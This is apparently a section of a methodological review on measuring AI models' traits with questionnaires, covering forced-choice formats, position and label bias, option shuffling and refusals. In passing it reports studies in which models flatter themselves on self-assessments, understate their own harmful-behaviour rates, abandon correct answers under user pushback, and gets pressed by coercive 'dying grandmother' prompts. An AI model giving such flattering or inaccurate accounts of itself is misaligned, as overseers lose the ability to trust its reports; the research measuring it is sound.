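GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability ratings and were also among the nine models tested. This may help in reducing flattering answers from those two models, because what matters is which answers they treat as attractive. It is less clear that the ratings suit people. If the 0.95 correlation with human ratings found for adjectives also held for the 60 statements, the typical error in predicting a human rating would be about 0.9 points, five times the largest gap within any pair.

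Desirability also depends on the situation and the culture. "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" both scored 9.00 for an adult in general, but the second may look better in an application for a job with tight deadlines. Reluctance to talk and opposition to public money for artists received almost equal ratings, but one could be much more acceptable than the other in some countries or political groups. Okada and colleagues recommend rechecking the ratings before using the method in another language or culture.

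### Forced choice without matched utilities

An earlier comparison, Li, Shi and colleagues' *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (2025), used looser matching and simpler scoring. It gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 120 statements of a Big Five inventory. In the forced-choice version, each model ranked three statements at a time, each from a different trait, by how well they described its "nature as an AI". A forward-keyed statement earned 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. The researchers averaged the results over five tests that grouped the statements differently.

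Statements in the same block could differ by up to two points on a ten-point desirability scale, so some blocks may still have had a more flattering answer. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were high in both formats. Extraversion was low to moderate on the Likert scale and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues consider the ranking result closer to the models' real characteristics. But one statement in every block has to come last, so a model that finds statements about parties somewhat less fitting than the others would repeatedly rank them last, even if it rated them moderately on their own.

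The study also reports more consistent answers with forced choice, using a different index for each format. The Likert index compares answers to forward-keyed items with recoded answers to reverse-keyed items, so it mainly reflects acquiescence. The forced-choice index measures whether a model ranks the same statements the same way when their order changes. The table's last column converts the Likert index back into the average gap between the two kinds of item on the seven-point scale.

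| Model | Forced-choice index | Likert index | Likert gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.824 | 0.333 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 | 1.0 |

Random rankings would score about 0.66 on the forced-choice index, because the index counts whichever order of two statements occurs more often in six presentations. A score of 0.784 is therefore only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect consistency. The Likert gaps are good evidence of acquiescence in these older models, but the two columns of indices can't show which format is more reliable.

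Li and colleagues also conclude that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature than Likert scales, but they varied temperature only for the forced-choice tests, so they have no Likert results to compare. They didn't use fake-good instructions either, so they didn't measure the effect on flattering answers.

Forced choice doesn't always change a finding. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose between three ways of managing the emotions they showed. More conscientious characters expressed their genuine feelings less often, and the result held when the model instead rated each strategy from 1 to 5 (a rank correlation of −0.52). However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a survey methodologist's warning that forced choice may replace one response effect with another. The new effect could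 be a preference for the left-hand statement, so Okada and colleagues randomised the sides.

### Flattery without an instruction to fake

Instructed faking measures how much a model can inflate its answers, which may differ from how much it inflates them without being told to. If a model's honest answers already contain some flattery, the same amount is probably present under the fake-good instruction and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The recovery test can't detect this flattery either, because adding a constant to every persona's score doesn't change the correlation.

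Some evidence suggests that models' ordinary answers are less flattering than they could be. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-assessments on Dark Triad scales with their answers under instructions to look good or bad. Most models lowered their scores when trying to look good, even when the context only implied that they should. The self-assessments may still be inaccurate, since a model could flatter itself moderately without being asked and more strongly when asked.

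In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' unprompted self-descriptions with their measured behaviour. The 12 model entries included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and some models were run both with and without extra reasoning. One of the nine evaluations measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. Blandfort and Pawar then asked the model to state its rate for each subject, or to choose which of two situations would make it do this more often.

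The rates that models stated directly had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates, compared with 0.22 for the paired choices. On PropensityBench, one of the evaluations of harmful behaviour, the direct answers understated the rate by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their correlation with behaviour was zero. Paired choices raised the correlation to 0.21. A model that has to choose between two situations can't give the same denial for both, as it can when asked about each directly.

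These pairs contrast two situations, not two traits, so the result supports comparative questions in general more than it supports matching statements for desirability. The improvement also may not reflect self-knowledge. Direct questions about "capable AI agents in general" reached a correlation of 0.16, and the average measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53. When the models saw the exact test questions, paired choices no longer did better than stated rates, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.24 respectively.

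### Scenarios, subtler wording and requests for honesty

Asking what to do in a specific scenario can make the flattering answer less obvious. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned self-report statements on four traits into such scenarios and compared the two formats in 25 models. A model's score on the statements often did not predict how it ranked against other models in the scenarios. Flattering self-reports could explain this mismatch, but so could the details of the scenarios. For example, a model may generally favour taking another person's perspective and still advise against it when that person's opinion is harmful.

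Subtler wording is also meant to reduce flattering answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports a test of items rewritten to contain fewer clues about the trait. On the Big Five Inventory, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in eight models' answers with the original wording and 24% with the new wording. Answers to the rewritten items were also closer to the replies the models were likely to generate in concrete situations. Contreras avoided items that ask a model to admit a fault, such as doing something "unnecessarily", because models uniformly disagree with them. One replacement is "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable". Even with such items, scores were barely related to people's ratings of the models' output, so neutral wording alone doesn't make self-reports accurate.

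Asking for honesty is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it works is poor. In *GenPT*, 15 personas with different levels of mental-health risk completed questionnaires under a neutral prompt, in a job interview with encouragement to show their best side, and in a confidential counselling room with an instruction to answer honestly. On a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, 71% of the answers that changed in the interview moved in the healthy direction, compared with 88% in the counselling room. Fewer answers may have changed in the counselling room, since agreement with the neutral condition was higher there (0.79, compared with 0.67 in the interview, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The counselling prompt also changed both the setting and the instruction, so a plain request for honesty could have a different effect.

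In the same study, personas also took projective tests, in which they interpreted ambiguous pictures and completed sentences. These tests did not show both stable scores and a drift towards healthy answers. But their scores for suicidal thoughts agreed poorly with those from the neutral condition, with agreement ranging from −0.42 to 0.05. Scores that vary this much between conditions are too noisy for the lack of drift to be evidence of accuracy.

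## How do option order and labels change a score, and does shuffling help?

On both rating scales and forced-choice tests, a model may favour an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or its letter or number (label bias). The usual remedy is option shuffling, which means asking the same item with its answers in different orders or under different labels and averaging the results.

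### Moving the text and the label separately

The simplest way to shuffle is to swap the option texts and leave the letters in place. An answer that was first and labelled A is then second and labelled B, so a change in the model's choices could come from the position or the letter. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to move texts and labels independently, which gives four layouts for a two-option item. The table shows these layouts for an item with a power-seeking option and a modest one, and how often two imaginary models would choose the power-seeking option in each.

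| Layout, from top to bottom | Power-seeking option is | Model with only a position bias | Model with only a label bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. power-seeking, B. modest | first, labelled A | 90% | 90% |
| A. modest, B. power-seeking | second, labelled B | 30% | 30% |
| B. power-seeking, A. modest | first, labelled B | 90% | 30% |
| B. modest, A. power-seeking | second, labelled A | 30% | 90% |

An ordinary swap uses only the first two layouts, where the two models look identical. Let $p_{1A}$ be the share of power-seeking choices when that option is first and labelled A, and so on for the other layouts. Then

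$$\text{position effect} = \frac{p_{1A} + p_{1B}}{2} - \frac{p_{2A} + p_{2B}}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{label effect} = \frac{p_{1A} + p_{2A}}{2} - \frac{p_{1B} + p_{2B}}{2} .$$

An ordinary swap measures $p_{1A} - p_{2B}$, which is the sum of the position effect and the label effect, so a preference for the last place and a preference for the letter A can cancel out and leave no visible gap. This cancellation does little harm to a score based on those two layouts, but the bias would reappear if another researcher used different labels.

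*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* uses an extended version of this design that also varies whether the question asks if the model approves of an action or opposes it. This makes eight versions of each question.

### What averaging does to a score

Suppose a model picks the power-seeking option 90% of the time when it is A and 30% of the time when it is B. The average is 60% and the gap is 60 percentage points.

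Researchers can also average on the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two shares become 2.20 and −0.85, and their mean is 0.67, which converts back to a probability of about 66%.

The two averages have different meanings. The 60% is how often the model would make the power-seeking choice if a coin toss decided the order. The 66% estimates how often it would do so with no bias at all, on the assumption that the bias raises the log-odds by some amount in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* makes this assumption when it models the two probabilities as

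$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the model's own position on the question, $m$ is the strength of the bias and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other as its position changes.

If the assumption holds, a stronger bias moves the ordinary average closer to 50%. In the next table, the model's preference stays fixed and only the bias changes.

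| Bias towards A | Power-seeking option is A | Power-seeking option is B | Ordinary average | Gap in points | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% | 66% | 0 | 66% |
| As in the example | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 | 66% |
| Twice as strong | 98% | 9% | 53% | 89 | 66% |

In the extreme case, a model always answers A. It makes the power-seeking choice every time in one order and never in the other, so its average is 50%, which looks like a moderate wish for power. An undecided model also averages 50%, but it scores 50% in each order. A shuffled score is therefore hard to interpret without the gap between the two orders, and researchers should report both.

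The log-odds average works best when the model's probabilities are available. If a model always picks A, the log-odds are infinite and their average is undefined. Sampled replies often produce a share of 0% or 100% by chance. The usual fix is to add half a reply to each count, but the result then depends on the number of replies. If a model makes the power-seeking choice in 10 of 10 replies in one order and 3 of 10 in the other, the corrected log-odds average is 76%. With the same shares but 100 replies per order, it is 90%. The ordinary average is 65% in both cases, so it is the safer choice for sampled replies near the ends of the scale.

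The ordinary average has a similar limit. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, average yes/no answers over opposite phrasings and warn that this cancels a bias only if the bias is additive and neither answer is already at 0% or 100%. At those extremes, part of the bias stays in the average.

### Early results, up to 2024

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter in the answer position, and repeated most questions with the answers in every possible order. They defined "A-bias" as the share of probability given to the letter A minus the share an unbiased model would give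 it. On a question with two options, a model that always answers A has an A-bias of 0.5.

Every model tested had a substantial bias towards the option labelled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and training a model to follow instructions didn't reduce it. The letters stayed in alphabetical order in this test, so A always came first and the result mixes position bias with label bias. The preference for A remained when the researchers also randomised the position of the letter A, so at least part of it was a label bias.

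After averaging over all orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split on nearly every question, whatever the model's size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the original answers had mostly reflected order and labels. For the smallest models, this is partly arithmetic, because the answers of a model that always picks A average out to an even split regardless of what it might otherwise prefer. The larger models had a weaker A-bias, so arithmetic explains less of their result. The models also had little reason to prefer one answer, because the questions asked about things a language model doesn't have, such as a sex or health insurance. Shuffling can therefore remove a bias without revealing an opinion or trait, because the model may not have one.

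In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same personality self-assessment with the answer options in different orders, and the scores changed. Three equivalent wordings of the prompt also led to very different scores. These models are now several generations old.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argued that option labels matter more than positions. According to *GYROval*, which summarises their work, Llama-30B answered A to 34.6% of a balanced set of exam questions and D to 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C, at 32.3%. Moving the labels to different positions barely changed the bias, but removing them reduced it a great deal. They measured bias as the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a model's success rate across the letters of the right answer. Without labels, this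 standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help, and neither did asking it to reason step by step.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated part of this work on 11 models, but the effect of shuffling varied so much between models that they didn't think they could rule out a position bias. To isolate the label bias, they replaced the letters with symbols that have no natural order and shuffled the symbols. The models still favoured some symbols over others. In a related test with two sets of replacement symbols, every model became less accurate and most became more biased. Unfamiliar labels are therefore useful for diagnosing a bias but may make the score worse.

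Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction that needs fewer prompts, called PriDe. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) say in *SCOPE* that it needs only 5% of the data to estimate a model's preference for each label. The method assumes that an answer's log-probability is the sum of a contribution from the text and a contribution from the label. If a researcher asks a few items with every text under every label, the texts contribute equally to each label's average, so any difference between the averages is label bias. The researcher can then subtract this bias from the log-probabilities for the other items, which need only one order each. For 1,000 items with four options, asking 50 items in four orders and the rest once takes 1,150 prompts instead of 4,000.

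The saving depends on access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial developers rarely provide. It also depends on the bias staying the same from item to item. That assumption may be reasonable for a long exam in a single format, but later results on moral questions make it doubtful for a mix of trait items.

### Why exam results don't carry over to trait items

Option order barely changes newer models' exam scores. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer) 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools, once with the answers in the original order and once with them shuffled. GPT-5 got 98.8% right in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling. Claude Opus 4 got 97.9% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.6% and 98.5%. Statistical tests put the difference within two percentage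 points for all three.

Average accuracy can hide a position bias, since random shuffling moves some right answers into the favoured place and others out of it. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, switched between right and wrong on 25–30% of the questions, while the six larger models did so on at most 6.2%. The small models switched about equally in both directions. Ku takes this balance as a sign of random answering, but a biased model could produce it too. A better sign is that no model chose some letters significantly more often than others.

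Even so, a model that passes this test could have a large bias on trait items. Suppose that listing an option first adds 1.5 to its log-odds and listing it second subtracts 1.5. On an exam question that the model would otherwise get right 99.3% of the time, its accuracy is 99.8% when the correct option comes first and 97.1% when it comes second, a gap of about 3 points. On a question where the model is undecided, the same bias makes it choose an option 82% of the time when that option comes first and 18% when it comes second, a gap of 64 points.

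*Decomposing Yes-No Bias* fits this explanation. The study tested ten leading models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, on 18 moral dilemmas with no correct answer. Reversing the question hardly changed a model's decision when it leaned clearly towards one side, but shifted the decision widely, usually in a consistent direction, when the model was close to undecided. Trait items also have no correct answer by design, so models may often be close to undecided on them.

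### What recent audits found

All 23 combinations had at least one measurable bias. The table gives three examples on a scale from −1 to 1. The first column measures how far a model departed from consistency when "yes" came before "no", with negative numbers meaning too many "no" answers. The next two columns split this departure into parts. The last column measures the preference for the affirmative verdict when the options were labeled A and B, after balancing both the labels and the order.

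| Model | Total bias with "yes" first | From the order | From the word | Preference for the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

A consistent model would say "no" half the time across the paired questions. Based on the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" about 95% of the time when "no" came second and 75% of the time when it came first. Putting "no" first reduced the model's bias but left most of it in place. Some replies from the two Claude models were unreadable, so their exact figures are less certain.

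GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased on the yes/no questions, but it clearly preferred the affirmative verdict with neutral labels and several other pairs of labels. Shuffling can't correct this preference, because an affirmative answer stays affirmative in any position and under any label. Like acquiescence, the preference shows up only when the researcher also reverses the question. Items that offer two courses of action with no "yes" or "approve" should be less affected.

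The direction of the order effect also depended on both the model and the option labels. On yes/no questions, both Gemini models favoured the first option, while every Claude model with a sizeable position bias favoured the last. With other labels, the same model could favour the opposite position. Researchers therefore can't safely estimate a bias in one format and subtract it from scores in another.

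More reasoning sometimes reduced bias. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position bias shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards the word "no" remained. Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at its highest setting, but with reasoning off, the words, order and labels of the options all biased its answers.

A small gap can also be misleading. GPT-5.4 mini's answers barely moved even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which suggests that the yes/no wording has little effect on it. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and in the fitted model its gap is small because a bias towards "no" and a bias towards the first option offset each other.

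Huang and Zhang found much smaller biases when they asked leading models about 240 moral situations. Before the user disagreed, the bias towards "yes" or "no" was at most 6.6 percentage points. But the models had stated a verdict earlier in the conversation, and they answered decisively on most of the situations. When the user then disagreed, the balance usually moved towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The bias in a new conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of the bias in a long one. The two studies share an author, so independent tests of the same models would be useful.

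Neither study used a trait questionnaire. *GYROval* comes closer. It tested 20 models on 224 situations involving cultural values, each with two defensible options. The main test always presented the options in the same order. An automatic check could tell which value each option represented in 141 items, and in 129 of those the option that counts towards the score came second. On those 141 items, a model that always chose the second option would score 91%, and one that always chose the first would score 9%.

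A pilot study had tried both orders and found no substantial effect, but its sample size, models and effect sizes were not recorded. The second options were slightly longer and contained more hedging, so a preference for careful wording could look like a preference for the second position. Asking every item in both orders would separate these preferences, because each option would appear in both positions.

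### Which orders to ask, and what they cost

Full permutation uses every possible order of the options. Cyclic permutation shifts the list by one position at a time (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), so each option appears once in every position. Two-way permutation uses only the original order and its reverse. The table shows how many prompts each method needs per item.

| Options | Two-way | Cyclic | Full |
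|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 120 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 5,040 |

With two options, the methods are identical, so there is little excuse for using only one order. Swapping the labels independently doubles the number of prompts from two to four.

With four unordered options, two-way permutation is not enough. A model that always picks the first position would choose the first and last answers half the time each, and never the two in the middle. Cyclic permutation treats all four answers equally and is usually the best compromise. *GYROval* cites results from Zheng and colleagues in which asking exam questions in four cyclic orders reduced the variation between letters by 8.7 points and raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

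Cyclic permutation mostly preserves which answers are next to each other, and an answer's neighbours can affect how often a model chooses it. When Jeong and colleagues moved the most similar wrong answer away from the right one, Claude 3 Haiku selected it 33% of the time, down from 42%. Using a few random orders would also vary the neighbours, but it would only approximately balance how often each answer appears in each position.

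Extra prompts are usually more useful for testing different option orders than for repeating the same one. *GYROval* asked most of its models every item 30 times at temperature 0, where repeated answers are nearly identical. Asking 15 times in each order would have taken the same number of prompts and shown the gap between the two orders. The paper also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers. With the same budget, its agreement with people was 60.9% when the question was only repeated and 62.5% when the order was also varied. That gain is small, but repetition also makes a biased score look more precise.

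Trait items have no right answers, so researchers can't use accuracy to check for bias. Among other measures, *GYROval* recommends the share of choices that go to each position across both orders, which should be 50% on a two-option item. It also recommends the conflict rate, which is the share of items on which the model's choice changes when the options swap places.

The share of choices is easier to interpret. The model that chose the power-seeking option 90% of the time as A and 30% of the time as B chose A in 80% of all replies, which clearly shows a bias. If each reply is an independent draw, its conflict rate is 66%. But an undecided model with no bias would have a conflict rate of 50% by chance. A high conflict rate can therefore come from indecision as well as bias, and researchers need repeated replies or token probabilities to distinguish them.

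### Reversing ordered answers

Shuffling works well for options that have no natural order, such as two courses of action, but the answers on a Likert scale are ordered. A shuffled list such as "Agree", "Strongly disagree", "Neutral", "Strongly agree", "Disagree" no longer looks like a scale, and a model may have to read it differently. Cyclic permutation also breaks the scale, by putting "Strongly agree" next to "Strongly disagree" in the middle of the list. Reversal is the only reordering that keeps every answer beside its natural neighbours.

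Averaging the scores from both orders also removes the simplest kind of position bias. Suppose a model's true answer is 3.5 and it moves every answer half a point towards the end of the list. It scores 4 when "Strongly agree" comes last and 3 when "Strongly agree" comes first, and the average is 3.5. As with acquiescence, this works only if the end of the scale doesn't cut either shift short. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for both ends of the list, or a preference for the middle, since the neutral answer is third in both versions.

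A researcher can reverse a numbered scale in two ways. The first is to list the answers from 5 to 1 while 5 still means "Strongly agree", which changes each answer's position but not its number. The second is to list them from 1 to 5 but let 1 mean "Strongly agree", which changes both. Comparing both versions with the original helps separate a preference for high numbers from a preference for the end of the list. Reversing the scale on only half the items, as Meyer and colleagues suggest, takes fewer queries, but it doesn't show how much the reversal changes the answer to any single item.

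Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested random option orders on a five-point agreement scale. One call to GPT-4o mini wrote an argument for an assigned stance, such as "Agree", and a second call read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. Averaging the second call's answers over five shuffled lists of options didn't substantially improve the match with the assigned stance. Without shuffling, the model recovered "Agree strongly" 93% of the time and "Agree" only 11%.

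Across the nine models in the study, a common error was to read a moderate stance as a strong one. Shuffling the options can't correct an error that comes from the argument or from how the model reads it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well shuffling removes position bias, and judging someone else's stance also differs from rating oneself. An extra answer such as "don't know" lies outside the scale, so its position has to be handled separately.

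### Removing the labels

A researcher can remove label bias by giving every option the same mark, such as a dash, and asking the model to repeat the text of its answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested this on 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and five sets of exam questions. They moved the right answer to each position and measured how much accuracy varied. Using dashes and full-text answers reduced the variance to about a third of its level with letters and took about 3% more computation.

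The benefit was uneven, with almost no overall change for Llama-3.1-8B and one of the Qwen models, or on the exam with ten options per question. Part of the improvement also came from a problem that trait questionnaires rarely have. In most of the tests, each prompt contained several solved examples, and their right answers moved to the same position as the question's right answer. Some models copied the pattern. Several scored above 95% on questions made of random words, where guessing gives 25%. In the one exam where Nowak and colleagues left the examples unchanged, the variance still fell to about half, and nine of the 13 models improved.

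Their method used a small language model to find the option closest in meaning to the reply. This is risky for a trait questionnaire because text embeddings are poor at distinguishing a statement from its opposite, such as "Agree" from "Disagree". Searching for the exact phrase is safer when the options are short and fixed. Marking the options with dashes also doesn't change their order, so researchers still need to vary it.

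Whatever method they use, researchers should check that the answers still depend on the content. Jeong and colleagues removed the labels and randomised the order of exam questions for Claude 3 Haiku. Either change alone made the model's choices more even across the answer positions and lowered accuracy by at most 3 points. Making both changes produced the most even choices, but accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, about what guessing would produce. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts. The drop could also come from a fault in matching unlabelled replies to the shuffled options, which is worth ruling out because two seemingly harmless changes brought accuracy close to chance. A trait questionnaire has no right answers to reveal such a problem, so researchers could mistake the more even choices for a successful correction.

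Asking for a free-text answer removes the list of options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* gave models a dilemma with two courses of action and had them write what they would do. Two other models, from different families, then classified the replies. One of these families shares a developer with several of the tested models. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Across the dilemmas, the decisions typically correlated at 0.87 with the models' separate ratings of how acceptable each course was, and equally with the average over the balanced yes/no questions.

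This is good evidence that balanced questions can recover most of what a model would say without fixed answer options. But the correlation compares dilemmas within each model, so it would be just as high if one method scored every dilemma higher by the same amount. Researchers who want to compare the level of a trait between models would also need to compare the two methods' average scores.

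## What happens to a score when the model will not pick an option?

Reverse keying, matched pairs and option shuffling correct for bias in a model's answers, so they don't help when the model won't pick an option. The researcher then has to decide what to record, and on a five-point scale that decision can change a trait score by more than a point.

### Recording a reply that isn't a plain answer

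Asked to rate "I worry about things" from 1 to 5, a model can avoid a plain answer in several ways.

| Kind of reply | Example | What researchers usually record |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." | Missing |
| Disclaimer, then an answer | "As an AI I have no feelings, but I would say 2." | 2 or missing, depending on the rule |
| Neutral essay | Two paragraphs on when worry helps and when it harms | Missing |
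| Middle option | "3" | 3 |
| Unreadable reply | "2 or 4" | Missing, or the item is asked again |

Coding rules differ most on disclaimers. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, count a reply as a refusal if it starts with a phrase from a list that includes "As an AI" and "I don't have". The second reply in the table is a refusal under that rule. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, accept a reply if it mentions exactly one of the answer options. A similar reply would usually count as an answer under their rule, so refusal rates from the two rules aren't comparable.

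Some essays counted as missing also lean toward one answer. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies that their search had rejected, ten from each of ten models. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion. But 63 replies argued for both sides of the question, 22 argued for only one side, and 6 refused to engage.

### Why dropping refusals biases a score

The simplest treatment is to average the answers that remain. Suppose a scale has ten items, scored from 1 to 5 after recoding, and a model answers six of them with a mean of 2 and refuses the other four. Dropping the refusals gives a score of 2. The six answers add up to 12, and the four missing ones could add anything from 4 to 20, so the mean over the full scale could lie anywhere from 1.6 to 3.2. If a model answers a share $r$ of the items with a mean of $\bar{x}$, then

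$$r\bar{x} + (1-r) \times 1 \;\le\; \text{full-scale mean} \;\le\; r\bar{x} + (1-r) \times 5 .$$

The gap between the two limits is $4(1-r)$. A model that refuses 40% of the items leaves 40% of the scale's range open.

Dropping refusals would do little harm if they fell on items at random, because the answered items would represent the rest. But on a dark-trait questionnaire, a model may well answer an item about enjoying attention and refuse one about taking revenge. If the four refused items would each have received a 4, the full-scale mean is 2.8, not 2. A second model with the same tendencies that answered every item would score 2.8 and look darker. Training a model to refuse the most loaded items could therefore lower its score from 2.8 to 2 without changing its other answers. Dropping refusals can also make the score too high, since a model may refuse items it would otherwise have rejected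 with a 1.

Refusals can also stop balanced keying from cancelling a bias that shifts every answer in the same direction. Suppose five of the ten items are forward-keyed and five are reverse-keyed, and the model refuses four of the forward-keyed ones, which on a dark-trait scale usually describe the bad quality outright. Five of the six remaining items are then reverse-keyed, so by the earlier formula the score is $\theta + (1 - 2 \times \tfrac{5}{6})\,b$, or about $\theta - 0.67b$. A model that adds a point to every answer would score two-thirds of a point too low.

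Comparisons between versions of one model have the same problem. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, measured it on questions about social groups where "unknown" was correct because the question gave too little information. Training the model to write in a different style made it answer these questions 0.8 percentage points more often on average. Training on the same prompts with the original, unedited replies made it answer 1.5 points less often. Most of the change in how often the model gave a stereotyped answer came from the change in how often it answered at all. The effects are small and the items don't measure traits, but Han's warning also applies to trait scores. If training changes which items a model answers, comparing the answered items can't show whether its preferences changed.

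When a model plays invented people, dropping refusals can change who is in the sample. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a sensitive questionnaire as 627 personas, three times each. The model refused at least once for 107 of them. Refusals were more common for personas who were aged 15–18, very religious or without a high-school education. Dropping those personas would leave an older, less religious and better-educated sample, so the paper reports refusals as a separate result.

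### Pressing models for an answer

In early work, researchers mostly tried to prevent refusals. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, which offers no neutral answer. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

To test the effect of pressing models to pick an option, researchers gave ten models a 62-statement test, first with only the answer options and then with four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". The strongest included the claim that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

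| Models | Valid answers without pressure | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | 0% | Almost none |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 0% and 2% | At least 81% valid |
| Llama 2 chat | 6.5% (smallest) to 45% (middle size) | More valid answers after plain instructions, few after threats |
| Mistral-7B, first version | 76% | 100% valid |
| Mistral-7B, second version | 71% | Worked best in its mildest form |

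These models are now several generations old, so the rates are of historical interest, but the objection that Röttger and colleagues draw from them still matters. They argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it takes under pressure is poor evidence of its values. This is persuasive when a score is supposed to describe ordinary conversations, where the refusal is itself the behaviour of interest. It is less persuasive when the score is supposed to predict what a model would do in a task that requires a decision. In that case the prompt should resemble the task, which a prompt about a dying grandmother rarely does.

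The study also compared multiple-choice answers with open ones. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Mistral-7B wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that had to take a clear stance on each statement. GPT-4 then classified the stances, matching human labels at least 99% of the time. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

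Both versions required a stance, so willingness to answer can't explain much of the difference. Acquiescence in the multiple-choice version could explain it, as could a habit of disagreeing in opinion pieces. Position bias is also possible, because the options that express agreement came last and the study didn't vary their order. Whatever the cause, the answer a model gave when pressed to choose often reversed when the format changed.

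Assigning the model a role is a gentler way to press it for an answer. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 21 psychological questionnaires with 777 items in total. Asked directly, the models gave usable answers to 70% of the items on average, ranging from 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the paper's example of an unusable reply, a model asked whether it prefers to meet new people at a party or talk to old friends might say that an AI can't attend parties, or that both are equally important. The average rose to 90% when a short prompt told the model it was a person taking a psychological test and asked for its authentic feelings.

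Scores moved by only about two to three per cent of the maximum, which Xie and colleagues consider acceptable. However, they calculated this from items the model had answered both with and without the role, so the figure excludes the items the role was meant to recover, which have no earlier answer to compare. The prompt also announces a psychological test, and in the experiment by Salecha and colleagues, a similar announcement was enough to make GPT-4's answers more flattering.

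### Refusals that the reading method hides

A refusal can also go unrecorded when the prompt does not pressure the model to answer. Suppose the model's next token has a 0.97 probability of starting a refusal, a 0.02 probability of being "1" and a 0.01 probability of being "4". Software that permits only the digits 1 to 5 rescales the last two probabilities to 67% and 33%. The expected answer is then 2.0, and the data do not distinguish it from the 2.0 of a model that would have answered without the restriction. The total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling, here 0.03, would reveal the refusal. Researchers who can read token probabilities can report that total with almost no extra work.

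Refusals hidden in this way caused much, but not all, of the mismatch Wang and colleagues found between first-token probabilities and written answers. They also caused a mismatch on a knowledge exam, where Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the moral scenarios section. Its written answers scored zero there, but the first-token method gave it a much higher score.

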